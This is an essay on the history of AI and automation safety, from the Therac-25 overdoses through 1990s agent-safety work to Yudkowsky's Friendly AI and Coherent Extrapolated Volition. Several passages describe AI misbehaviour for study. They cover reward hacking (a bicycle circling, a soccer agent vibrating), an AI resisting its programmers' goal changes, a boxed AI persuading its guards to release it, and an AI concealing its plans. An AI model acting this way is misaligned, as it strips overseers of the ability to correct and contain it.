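The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The radiation had overwhelmed the sensors, so the display showed that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed "P" to proceed. The patient, who had felt something like an electric shock, was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she did not know anything was wrong until he pounded on the door. He had been prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months later.

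Three weeks later, the same operator made the same quick correction, and a second patient died. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. An AECL engineer said he couldn't reproduce it, but he succeeded after Hager told him to type faster.

The Therac-20 had the same software fault. At the University of Chicago, its fuses blew whenever a new class of students arrived and began editing the settings in unusual ways. Nobody got hurt, because the protective circuits kept the beam off. The machine's years of apparently safe use had depended on those circuits, so they were not evidence that the software would be safe without them.

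An accident in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. While the machine was being set up, the program repeatedly added 1 to a counter and checked the turntable's position whenever the counter was not zero. But the counter could hold nothing higher than 255, so every 256th time it went back to zero and the program skipped the check. An operator pressed "set" at exactly that moment, and a patient due to receive 86 rads received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000. This is the kind of sudden jump Parnas had in mind. AECL fixed the error by making the program store a constant number instead of counting.

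AECL had many earlier chances to find the danger. After the first overdose, in Georgia in June 1985, a hospital physicist asked the company whether the beam could come on without spreading out. Its engineers said it could not. After the second, in Ontario, they blamed a small switch, although they could not reproduce the fault. They replaced the switch system and announced that the machine was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". A consultant recommended an independent device to check the turntable, but AECL did not install one then.

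When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn in December 1985, the staff did not suspect the machine, partly because of the claimed improvement. They even X-rayed the woman's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL wrote to them that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused the injury, and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis had given the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, but it covered only hardware failures, not programming errors. In both this analysis and Garwin's calculation, experts carefully estimated the risks they could count and left out more important ones.

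After the second Yakima accident, American and Canadian regulators told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment with the Therac-25. The final repairs included a circuit that could shut off the beam without the software, and an independent check on the turntable. Leveson and Turner warned against blaming individual bugs for the accidents, because "There is always another software bug." It was more useful to ask why a single bug could kill someone.

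### Explanations of accidents

Factory robots had already killed people in much simpler ways. In January 1979, Robert Williams climbed into a storage rack at a Ford plant in Michigan to fetch parts, and the arm of a retrieval machine that could not detect him struck him on the head. In 1981, Kenji Urada entered a fenced area at a Kawasaki plant in Japan to work on a robot that was not completely off. It could not detect him either, and its arm crushed him against another machine.

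In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why keeping a person in charge is often a poor safeguard. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to people. The operator then spends most of the time watching a machine that rarely fails, which people do badly, and gradually loses the skill needed to take over. But when something unusual happens, the operator needs more skill than ever. Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in giving decisions to a computer because it makes them faster or better than people do, then asking people to check them. The Therac-25 operator had a related problem, since she was supposed to notice danger but the machine's display indicated that the dose was too low.

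The sociologist Charles Perrow was interested in whole organisations. In *Normal Accidents*, published in 1984, he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that meet two conditions:

- **Interactive complexity:** the parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't immediately understand.
- **Tight coupling:** one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack or time to intervene.

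A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. A university is complex too, but a mistake in one department usually spreads slowly, while workers on a tightly coupled assembly line can normally see what has gone wrong. Perrow added that safety devices can make matters worse because they add complexity. Borning gave an example from the first space shuttle, which carried several computers in case one failed. A fault in how the computers synchronised delayed the launch. A programmer had introduced the fault while repairing an earlier bug, and it had a 1 in 67 chance of appearing each time the system started.

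Perrow concluded that people should abandon some technologies, including nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Nancy Leveson, who later investigated the Therac-25, thought that engineers could do more to prevent accidents. She worked in system safety, a discipline that developed largely around American missile programmes and treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators and organisation. In a 1986 survey of software safety and her 1995 book *Safeware*, she set out a method in which engineers first identify the dangerous states, such as a strong beam with no target in place. They then try to make those states impossible or, failing that, to detect them and limit the damage.

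Leveson also distinguished safety from reliability. A program can meet its specification exactly and still kill someone, while an unreliable program may be harmless if it always fails by switching off. The same bug killed patients on one Therac machine but only blew fuses on the other, which supports her view over Perrow's more fatalistic one. Her method is harder to apply to nuclear warning, where there is no obviously safe state to fall back on because failing to respond can also be a disaster.

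### Contact with AI safety

This work could have been a starting point for research on safe AI, but the two fields had little contact. Most people who later worried about superintelligence drew on Good and on philosophy, and focused on machines that did not yet exist. Safety engineers studied past accidents, and their usual advice about AI was to keep it away from anything dangerous. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, a Nautilus Institute essay, still recommends prohibiting "unassurable technologies like AI" in nuclear command systems. This advice may be wise, but it offers little guidance to someone already building an AI system.

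Leveson's method was also technically difficult to apply to trained neural networks. It works best when engineers can say what each component is supposed to do, and nobody writes such a description for a network's millions or billions of connections.

The Dutch researcher Roel Dobbe has tried to bring the fields together. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, from 2022, he drew seven lessons for AI from Leveson's work. He argued that harm comes from how people and institutions use a model as well as from the model, so researchers can't make a system safe by improving the model alone. With Inioluwa Deborah Raji, he used real accidents to criticise the narrow focus of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential research agenda from 2016. Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who worked on machine learning in industry and found that established methods of hazard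 analysis could help them look for harms more systematically.

Engineers can therefore treat a neural network as a part they don't trust and put independent limits around it, as AECL eventually did with its software. This works even if nobody understands the network. But the Therac-25's software did not plan ways around an interlock. A barrier designed for accidents may not hold against a system that can plan, such as the machine Good had imagined, which chose the man who operated its off switch.

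Bainbridge's problem has returned to warfare. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, though many people may have been checking targets at the same time. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. In November 2026, Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* described press reports that cited American officials and blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

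Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. That could be true even if the press accounts are right, since old information and an ignored warning can cause a disaster when every program works as designed. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

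## How did AI researchers of the 1990s try to make agents safe?

Safety became a practical question for AI researchers once they built programs that could act on people's files. Samuel's checkers program could only move pieces on a board, but by the early 1990s Oren Etzioni and his colleagues at the University of Washington were building "softbots" (software robots), which took a request from a user and worked out which commands to give the computer. A softbot could do much of what its user could do by typing, so even one that wasn't clever could destroy a year's work.

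In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers found a credible way to make them safe. The title refers to Asimov's first law, which forbids robots from harming people. They cited Leveson's 1986 survey of software safety only to ask how her subject related to theirs, and they left the question open.

"The First Law of Robotics" (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives two examples of the problem Wiener had described, in which a machine follows its orders and still causes harm. A construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A softbot told to bring disk use below 90 per cent deletes irreplaceable files without backing them up.

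### Weld and Etzioni's planner

One way to prevent such harm is to give the agent a utility function, which ranks every possible state of the world. Weld and Etzioni thought this would be too slow, because the agent would have to search for the best plan and, in the worst case, examine every plan. Making the agent prove that each action was harmless would also take too long. Engineers could instead design safe reactions by hand, but they would have to redo them for every new goal and for every user with a different idea of harm.

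So Weld and Etzioni chose something less expressive that an ordinary planning program could handle. A planner has a list of actions, with the conditions each one needs and the effects it has, and it looks for a sequence that achieves the goal. They added two kinds of constraint:

- **dont-disturb:** the agent must never make this condition false, even if a user orders it to.
- **restore:** the agent may make this condition false while it works, but should make it true again before it finishes, unless that conflicts with the order.

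Suppose a disk is 93 per cent full, and a file called paper.tex takes up 4 per cent of it and has no backup. The user has given the agent this constraint, in which ∨ means "or":

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

For every file f, either a copy is on tape or the file still exists. The user now asks for disk use below 90 per cent, and the planner proceeds like this:

1. It finds that the command "rm paper.tex", which deletes the file, would bring disk use down to 89 per cent.
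2. It compares the effect of the command with the constraint. After the deletion paper.tex would no longer exist, so the constraint would hold only if a copy were on tape. There is no copy, so the command is a threat.
3. It checks whether the effect was true from the start, in which case the command would change nothing. But paper.tex does exist.
4. It checks whether the command deletes the file only under some condition that it could prevent. It does not.
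5. It can therefore either copy paper.tex to tape before deleting it, or reject the command and look for another way to free up space.

If there is no tape drive and nothing else to delete, the agent refuses the request. The check is quick because the planner only has to compare each effect of a new action with each part of each constraint.

A dont-disturb constraint covers only what was true when the agent received its order. If the agent has to keep someone's files private and one of them is already public, it may leave that file alone. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every such constraint, so users can add as many as they like without contradicting themselves. Asimov's law also forbids harm through inaction, while these constraints always allow the agent to do nothing.

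Restore constraints require an agent to clean up after itself. For example, an agent that searches old, compressed mail has to uncompress the files first, and should compress them again afterwards. The planner first finds a safe way to carry out the order and then adds steps to clean up, so it may choose a method that makes a permanent mess when another method would have made none. Weld and Etzioni had not met this problem in the cases they had tried because, they explained, most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are easy to reverse.

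Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that there were limits they could not express. Some orders require an agent to use things up: "To make an omelet, you have to break some eggs." It is hard to decide how many, and an agent might have to compare every possible plan to find the one that uses the fewest. They also had no efficient way to weigh a small harm against a large benefit.

Some researchers considered agents that would stop people from harming themselves, much as a computer requires confirmation before deleting all of a user's files. They expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying. It might tidy up while someone was still working, or neglect its instructions because it was constantly looking for dangers to prevent.

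The most serious limits came from their assumptions. The agent had to have complete information about the relevant parts of the world, nothing else could change that world, and every action had to have exactly the expected effects. If a colleague edits paper.tex between the backup and the deletion, the agent destroys the new version while its records still show that the file is backed up. The agent also protects only what somebody has thought to list, so a user who lists documents but forgets photographs may lose the photographs.

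In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article for engineers, Clarke (1993) had considered what the laws implied for information technology. He concluded that Asimov's own stories show that a set of rules can't reliably constrain a robot. Weld and Etzioni did not really dispute this. They offered their two constraints to illustrate the technical problems, and raised more questions than they answered.

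### Agents that learn, and agents that are unsure

An agent that changes its own behaviour is harder to check than a planner with fixed actions. Diana Gordon, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, took up this problem in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), which she presented as a response to Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni's 1994 paper *The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)*. Since nobody can test a program directly for "harm", she began with specific properties such as "Never delete a user's file".

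Gordon represented an agent's plan as a finite-state automaton, a diagram of the states the agent can be in and the actions that take it from one to another. Before anyone used the agent, a program called a model checker would search every state the plan could reach and either confirm that the plan had a given property or produce a counterexample. A model checker had already found an error that would have caused a system for protecting buildings from earthquakes to make the shaking worse.

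Her main example is a mission to another planet. One rover collects samples far away, a second carries them back, and a lander receives them and sends data to Earth. One property is that the second rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting. Another is that whenever the first rover delivers something, the lander eventually receives something. She pointed out that even in this small example, most readers could not tell from the three diagrams whether the properties hold.

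Learning can break a property that held before, so the agents have to check their plans again after each change, perhaps in the middle of an emergency. Checking quickly gets harder as agents are added. The two rovers have two states each and the lander has three, which makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. Twenty agents with three states each would have about 3.5 billion.

Gordon found that some changes need no new check. If the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander can delete "transmit" from its plan. This only removes things the agents might have done, so a property that held for every possible sequence of actions still holds. Other changes can create new sequences, so they need a check. For these she wrote algorithms that examined only the parts of the plan affected by the change, and one of them was up to half a billion times faster than rechecking the whole plan.

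This was an advance on Weld and Etzioni, whose agent did not learn. But Gordon's method needs a plan that someone can write out as a diagram of states, which a trained neural network does not provide. And a person still has to choose the properties.

David Pynadath and Milind Tambe, at the University of Southern California, responded to the call in 2001 by addressing uncertainty. They had worked on Electric Elves, a team of software assistants that rescheduled meetings, chose presenters and tracked people's locations. The assistants used adjustable autonomy, which Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe define in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* as an agent varying its own autonomy by handing decisions to others, typically people, in key situations.

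The researchers tried the system on themselves. An early version, which learned from examples when to act alone, made some embarrassing mistakes. One assistant cancelled its owner's meeting with a division director. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, and a third volunteered its owner for a presentation he did not want to give.

Their later agents used a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which each action leads to various states with known probabilities and rewards. The agent chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Pynadath and Tambe let users add constraints that forbade or required particular behaviour, and proved that their algorithm would obey these constraints.

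A user might want such a constraint instead of a large penalty because an agent may still risk the penalty if it is unlikely enough. Suppose that cancelling a meeting saves 2 units of time but has a 1 per cent chance of offending the director, which counts as a loss of 100 units. The expected loss is only 1 unit, so an agent that weighs expected losses against gains will cancel the meeting unless the user forbids it. But an agent that refused to take any risk of harm could do almost nothing, because most actions carry some risk.

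### The bicycle that went in circles

Other researchers found that the numerical reward in reinforcement learning can easily go wrong. If a program is rewarded only at the end of a long task, it may rarely reach the reward by chance and so have little to learn from. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called shaping. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) compare this to teaching a dog to fetch slippers by rewarding it first for going into the closet, then for approaching the slippers, then for picking them up.

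Randløv and Alstrøm tried to train a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point. It earned reward on the half of each circle where it approached the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

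*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a similar fault in a simulated soccer player. The player's designers rewarded it for touching the ball because possession matters in soccer. It learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. Both faults are early cases of reward hacking.

Ng and colleagues found a way to add rewards safely. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives the extra reward

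F = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later is worth compared with a reward now. When γ is 1, later rewards count in full, and the extra reward is the change in potential. The agent then loses as much by retreating from the goal as it gained by approaching it.

Klassen's (2016) slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* use a penalty of 1 for every step and a bonus of 3 for every step toward the goal. Suppose the bicycle goes around a loop of four places, A, B, C and D. A is farthest from the goal and has a potential of 0, B and D each have a potential of 3, and C is nearest, with a potential of 6.

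| Step | Cost of the step | Bonus for approaching only | Bonus from potentials, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | +3 | 3 − 0 = +3 |
| B to C | −1 | +3 | 6 − 3 = +3 |
| C to D | −1 | 0 | 3 − 6 = −3 |
| D to A | −1 | 0 | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| Whole lap | −4 | +6 | 0 |

With the first kind of bonus, each lap earns 6 − 4 = 2. If the goal is worth 100, a bicycle that circles for long enough will earn more than one that rides to the goal. With the second kind, the bonuses cancel out and each lap loses 4, so the bicycle earns more by leaving the loop and heading for the goal.

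The same cancellation happens on any route. The agent gains a place's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves, so when γ is 1, the total bonus for a journey is the potential of the end minus the potential of the start. The bonus therefore can't change which route is best. Ng and colleagues proved that this holds for discounted rewards too, and that any other kind of bonus for moving between states may mislead the agent unless the designer knows more about its environment.

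The method also makes learning faster if the potentials are well chosen. In one of their tests, an agent crossed a grid and moved in the direction it intended 80 per cent of the time. They estimated the number of steps remaining by dividing the agent's distance from the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. A position 8 squares from the goal, for example, had a potential of −10.

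The theorem guarantees only that the extra rewards do no damage. If the original reward is wrong, the agent will still learn the wrong behaviour, and probably sooner. Wiener's bottle factory would still go bankrupt, because its main goal was wrong.

### Learning the goal from behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, two of the three researchers who proved that theorem, also worked on where the main reward should come from. Russell had proposed in 1998 that a machine might infer it by watching someone act. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first methods for doing this. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the observed behaviour is the best possible and looks for a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the best behaviour under a given reward.

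According to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), Ng and Russell wanted to model animals such as foraging bees and to let machines learn skills from experts. Safety was not their main reason for inferring rewards from behavior. A machine could instead copy an expert's actions, but it might not know what to do in a new situation. Ng and Russell thought the reward was "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", in a passage quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. For example, a car that has learned that its driver cares about speed and keeping a distance can apply this on a road the driver has never used.

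Ng and Russell saw that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. If every state has a reward of zero, for example, all behaviour is equally good, so a reward of zero is consistent with anything a person does. They therefore looked for rewards that made the observed behaviour clearly better than the alternatives, which ruled out zero everywhere but still left many possibilities.

The shaping theorem shows that adding a potential-based bonus to a reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so nobody can tell from an expert's best behaviour whether the expert's reward includes one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out this ambiguity for several kinds of data and found that many rewards often fit equally well even with unlimited data. Some of the ambiguity is harmless because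 the rewards that fit would lead a machine to act in the same way, but it does harm when two rewards agree in everything the machine has seen and disagree in a new situation.

The assumption that people act optimally causes more trouble. A machine that watches someone lose at chess and assumes perfect play will conclude that they wanted to lose. Still, the idea of inferring goals from behavior turned out to matter a great deal for safety, because it meant designers might not have to specify a machine's purpose correctly themselves. Russell returned to it in the 2010s with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

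### "What if we do succeed?"

Russell had raised the broader question in 1995, in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. Its last chapter has a section titled "What if we do succeed?" The section begins with a scene from David Lodge's novel *Small World*, in which someone asks a panel of literary theorists what would follow if they were right. None of them seems to have thought about it. Russell and Norvig wrote that AI researchers could be similarly confused if asked what would happen if they succeeded.

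The passage is short and offers no theory of what might go wrong. In Edge's *Defining Intelligence*, Russell recalled that the picture had looked fairly balanced in 1994. He thought success in AI could bring enormous benefits but might also cause massive unemployment, and that machines smarter than people obviously raised an issue of control. He compared this to a gorilla asking whether its ancestors should have produced humans. But he did not yet have a clear idea of exactly why people would fail to keep control.

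The book became the standard introduction to AI, so a great many students had the question in their textbook. The rest of the book taught them to build rational agents, which choose the actions most likely to achieve their objectives. The designer supplied those objectives, and most of the book's techniques took them as given. The second edition, from 2003, warned that if the designer of a vacuum-cleaning agent measures its performance by how much dirt it picks up, the agent can do well by dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again.

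### Machine ethics and its critics

Some philosophers thought that machines needed moral judgement of their own. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser compared two ways to build such machines in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000). Programmers could work from the top down, by giving the machine an ethical theory to apply, or from the bottom up, by letting it learn right and wrong from experience, somewhat as a child does.

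A machine that tries to produce the greatest total happiness has to predict the consequences of its actions. Those consequences go on indefinitely, so someone must decide where it should stop calculating. A machine that learns its morals may learn the wrong ones, and its makers may not notice.

Philosophers also disagree about which theory is right, so Allen and his colleagues looked for a test that did not depend on one. They considered a moral version of Turing's test, in which a judge questions a person and a machine about moral matters and tries to tell which is which. But the judge might recognise the machine because it behaved better than the person, so they suggested asking the judge which was less moral. The machine would pass if the judge did not pick it more often than the person. They doubted that passing would be enough, since people may reasonably expect more of a machine than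 of one another.

In *Moral Machines* (2008), Wallach and Allen thought engineers would need to combine the two approaches, and that machines could acquire moral abilities by degrees. A gun with a childproof lock makes no decisions, but it has what they called operational morality because its designers' values are part of its design. A program that can assess some of the moral features of a situation, such as a system that advises doctors on ethical problems, has functional morality. They expected engineers to build more systems of this kind long before anyone built a machine with full moral understanding.

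Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, gave an ethical principle to a small robot that reminded patients to take their medicine. They described it in a 2010 Scientific American article, arguing that robots would need ethical principles and that the first question was which ones. If a patient refuses the medicine, the robot has to decide whether to accept this, remind them again later or tell a doctor. Ethicists judged particular cases, and a learning program found a principle that fitted their answers. The robot used it to weigh the harm of a missed dose against the patient's right to decide. This method works best where experts mostly agree and designers can list the relevant considerations in advance.

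Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thought trying to build ethical machines was a mistake. In a 2011 paper subtitled *Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach*, he argued that people have never agreed on a system of ethics and often fail to follow the ones they profess, so a very powerful machine that was only as ethical as people are would still be dangerous. He wanted machines to be "inherently safe and law abiding", not to debate right and wrong. His alternative, which he called "AI safety engineering", included proofs that a system would stay safe as it improved itself, ways of confining dangerous systems, and review boards that could stop some research.

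Yampolskiy was right that machine ethics concentrated on what a machine should value and had less to offer on how to make sure it did. Randløv and Alstrøm knew what they wanted their bicycle to do, and a moral theory would not have kept it from riding in circles. But safety also raises questions of value, because someone has to define harm before engineers can prove that a machine is safe, and people disagree about that too. For example, a robot may harm a patient's health by accepting a refusal, or their freedom by overriding it. Weld and Etzioni had listed how to define harm as their first question in 1994, but they answered it only for things as definite as a file on a disk.

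## How did Friendly AI become a project outside universities?

In March 1993, a year before Weld and Etzioni called for safe softbots, Vernor Vinge spoke at a NASA symposium about machines that he thought nobody could make safe. Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, including *True Names*, the story for which Minsky wrote his afterword. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this event the Singularity because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would stop working at that point. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

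The people who took Vinge most seriously met on mailing lists. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, started an institute to bring about the Singularity, then came to think that the machine he wanted to build might kill everyone.

### Vinge on confinement

Vinge took the idea of a runaway from Good, but thought Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits. Eric Drexler, who wrote about nanotechnology, had suggested confining such machines with physical barriers or built-in rules and using only their results. Vinge argued that neither would work.

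He argued that barriers would not contain a superhuman AI by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner can send out only a little information, but has years to think of "helpful advice" that would also set him free. At that ratio, one day for the masters is about 2,700 years for the prisoner. He also argued that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, so competitors would build machines without them. He thought competition would defeat laws against superhuman AI too, because they would only ensure that someone else got it first.

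Vinge's prisoner story shows that people who act on a machine's advice have not really confined it. But the story assumes that the machine wants to get out, which Vinge did not explain. It also applies less well to a machine that is allowed to output only things people can check, such as mathematical proofs. His point about competition is harder to answer because it assumes nothing about what the machine wants.

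In 2002 Yudkowsky tested the first argument by playing the part of the AI himself. Two volunteers were sure they would never release a confined AI, and each agreed to a typed conversation of at least two hours. Both let him out. He kept the conversations secret, so nobody else could judge what had persuaded them or whether it would work on a trained guard. He later played three more games for larger stakes and lost two of them.

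### Yudkowsky's change of mind

The Extropians were transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. Their mailing list, which began in 1991, let professors and amateurs argue on equal terms. Its subscribers included the economist Robin Hanson, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Yudkowsky, who was born in 1979 and, according to Wikipedia's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, attended neither high school nor college.

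In his first essays, from 1996 onwards, Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. His reasoning went roughly like this:

1. If anything is truly right or valuable, a superintelligence will discover what it is, better than people can, and act accordingly.
2. If nothing is, then no outcome is worse than any other, so nothing is lost by building the machine.
3. So people should build it.

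The first step confuses knowing what is right with being motivated to do it. A machine might understand morality perfectly and still not act on it. In a December 2004 message, Yudkowsky blamed his mistake partly on adults who had kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought this was false of people, and in defending that view he had convinced himself of a much stronger claim about machines.

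Bostrom raised the objection on the list in December 1998, writing that he was not at all certain a superintelligence would be moral, since some very intelligent people are also very wicked. Yudkowsky (1998) had written that if the beings that came after the Singularity were not bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem". So by the age of nineteen he knew the objection and understood what would follow if it was right, but he had not yet changed his plans.

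A smaller question did that in 2000, as Yudkowsky recalled in his 2008 essay *That Tiny Note of Discord*. It occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. His theory implied that if life was meaningless, respecting their preferences would not be right either. But these people would then have a reason to oppose his project. One of them might be Brian Atkins, who was funding the launch of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky founded that year. Atkins presumably wanted to live either way, and Yudkowsky did not want him to pay for something he would regret.

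Yudkowsky therefore set out to design a backup morality, for use if the machine found no meaning in the universe. This forced him to ask what a programmer would have to write, which he could no longer leave to the machine's superior wisdom. He gave this account eight years later, but a message he sent to the Extropians in November 2000 supports it. He told them he used to be "somewhat cavalier" about the issue because he had assumed by default that morality was objective (Yudkowsky, 2000).

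Yudkowsky now thought that good behaviour needed deliberate design, but he still expected to succeed and was in a hurry to start. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, also from 2008, he wrote that in late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 designs and realised what they would have done. He decided to stop and admit that he was not ready to write code. He found this hard to say because AI enthusiasts gave credit to people who had a program, or at least said they could write one if paid.

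In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, Burden (2023) could not establish exactly when the Institute turned from building advanced AI to making it safe. Yudkowsky was the Institute's main researcher, but his essay dates only his own decision.

### A goal system open to correction

Between these two changes of mind, in June 2001, the Institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length document that used "Friendly AI" for systems that make plans in the real world and benefit people rather than harm them. Yudkowsky ruled out any method that relied on the AI being stupid, misinformed or locked up, because such methods might work for a while and then fail completely. He did not favor Asimov's laws either. He wanted an AI that would let its programmers correct their mistakes, including mistakes about what it should want.

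Yudkowsky argued that an AI with fixed goals has a reason to stop its programmers from changing them. If an AI has three goals, G1, G2 and G3, and its programmers want to delete G3, it predicts that after the deletion its future self will pursue only G1 and G2. That future would satisfy two of its three present goals, while stopping the programmers would lead to one that satisfies all three, so it stops them. The AI needs no fear of death or love of freedom to do this. Yudkowsky had therefore supplied the kind of reason missing from Wiener's comparison with a Greek slave.

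Yudkowsky noticed that the problem does not arise for goals that are only means to an end. If an AI collects firewood to keep a house warm, and then learns that the house has no fireplace, it loses nothing by giving up the firewood. He proposed making the highest goals work the same way. The AI would treat its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside itself, and would treat what its programmers said as evidence about that thing. He called this external reference semantics.

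He gave a worked example. The AI thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that some action, X, is Friendly. It expects its programmers usually to say so if it is, and to be even more likely to object if it is not. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, it expects the following:

| What the programmers type | Worlds where X is Friendly | Worlds where X is unFriendly | New probability that X is Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
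| "X is Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| "X is unFriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

The last column is the number of Friendly worlds in each row divided by the total number of worlds in that row. One sentence from the programmers almost settles the question, even though the AI was fairly confident beforehand. Their silence is slight evidence for X, because they are more likely to comment on something bad.

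The AI also has a reason to consult its programmers. In another of his examples, it has a 90 per cent chance of choosing the right description of Friendliness if it consults them and 50 per cent if it does not. Preventing them from correcting it would cut off its best source of information about what it is trying to do. Russell proposed a mathematical version of much the same idea in the 2010s.

Yudkowsky saw that this could easily go wrong. If the AI's goals change whenever someone types certain words, the words may become its real goal, and it could type them itself. In one of his imaginary dialogues, the AI concludes that it is supposed to make its programmer satisfied with its goals, and offers to rewire his brain. In the next version, it agrees to be corrected, but it has already transformed the American Midwest while they were talking. In the last version, the AI thinks for a few seconds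 and checks what the programmer meant before doing anything.

To avoid the first of these failures, the AI has to understand that the programmers' words are about something beyond the words themselves, much as a person understands that holding a match under a thermometer does not warm the room. Yudkowsky described what such an AI would believe but not how to build one that believed it. He warned that labelling a number "probability" was not enough, because a program might still treat it as the adjustable strength of a goal. The design was also circular. The AI would trust its programmers' judgement of Friendliness because they had typed in that their judgement was good. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not remove this circularity, but thought it was not fatal.

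Another problem is that the AI welcomes correction only while it thinks the programmers know something it does not. A much more intelligent AI might conclude that it understood their wishes better than they did. If it was wrong, it would have no more reason to accept correction than the AI with three fixed goals.

The document also proposed a "flight recorder", which would store enough information to reconstruct any past moment of the AI's thinking. Before an AI could hide its plans, it would have to form the intention to do so, and investigators could search the record for that moment indefinitely, with better tools each year. Yudkowsky thought a full version would be too expensive for the Institute. As a cheaper substitute, he suggested that the AI write readable summaries of its thoughts to a record it could not alter.

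Three years later he wrote that he had not got the theory right, "not even close", though he could still see in it the beginnings of his next proposal.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

An AI designed to find out what Friendliness is still needed a description of what to look for. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, started with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky used "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

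He then applied this to all of humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. It would act only where those wishes agreed. This was partly an answer to the problem Minsky had raised in 1984, that people do not have one clear set of wishes for a programmer to write down.

Yudkowsky described three ways in which the AI's picture of someone's volition might be unreliable:

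- **Spread:** the AI can't predict what the person would want.
- **Muddle:** the person's wishes contradict each other. For example, someone may complain if they get a banana and also if they don't.
- **Distance:** the conclusion is far from anything the person would now recognise. Fred would accept the point about the boxes at once, but other conclusions might take him years of education to understand.

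The AI would consider how strong and clear people's preferences were, as well as how many people held them, so a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. It would also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can follow today, the AI should not make everyone eat it, but perhaps it should stop people from destroying it all.

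He chose this roundabout procedure mainly because programmers have no right to more of a say than anyone else, and because they may be morally wrong without knowing it, like people who thought slavery was normal. Building a fixed list of good principles into a superintelligence might impose one period's errors forever. If humanity's extrapolated wishes were against the whole plan, the AI was supposed to replace itself or shut down.

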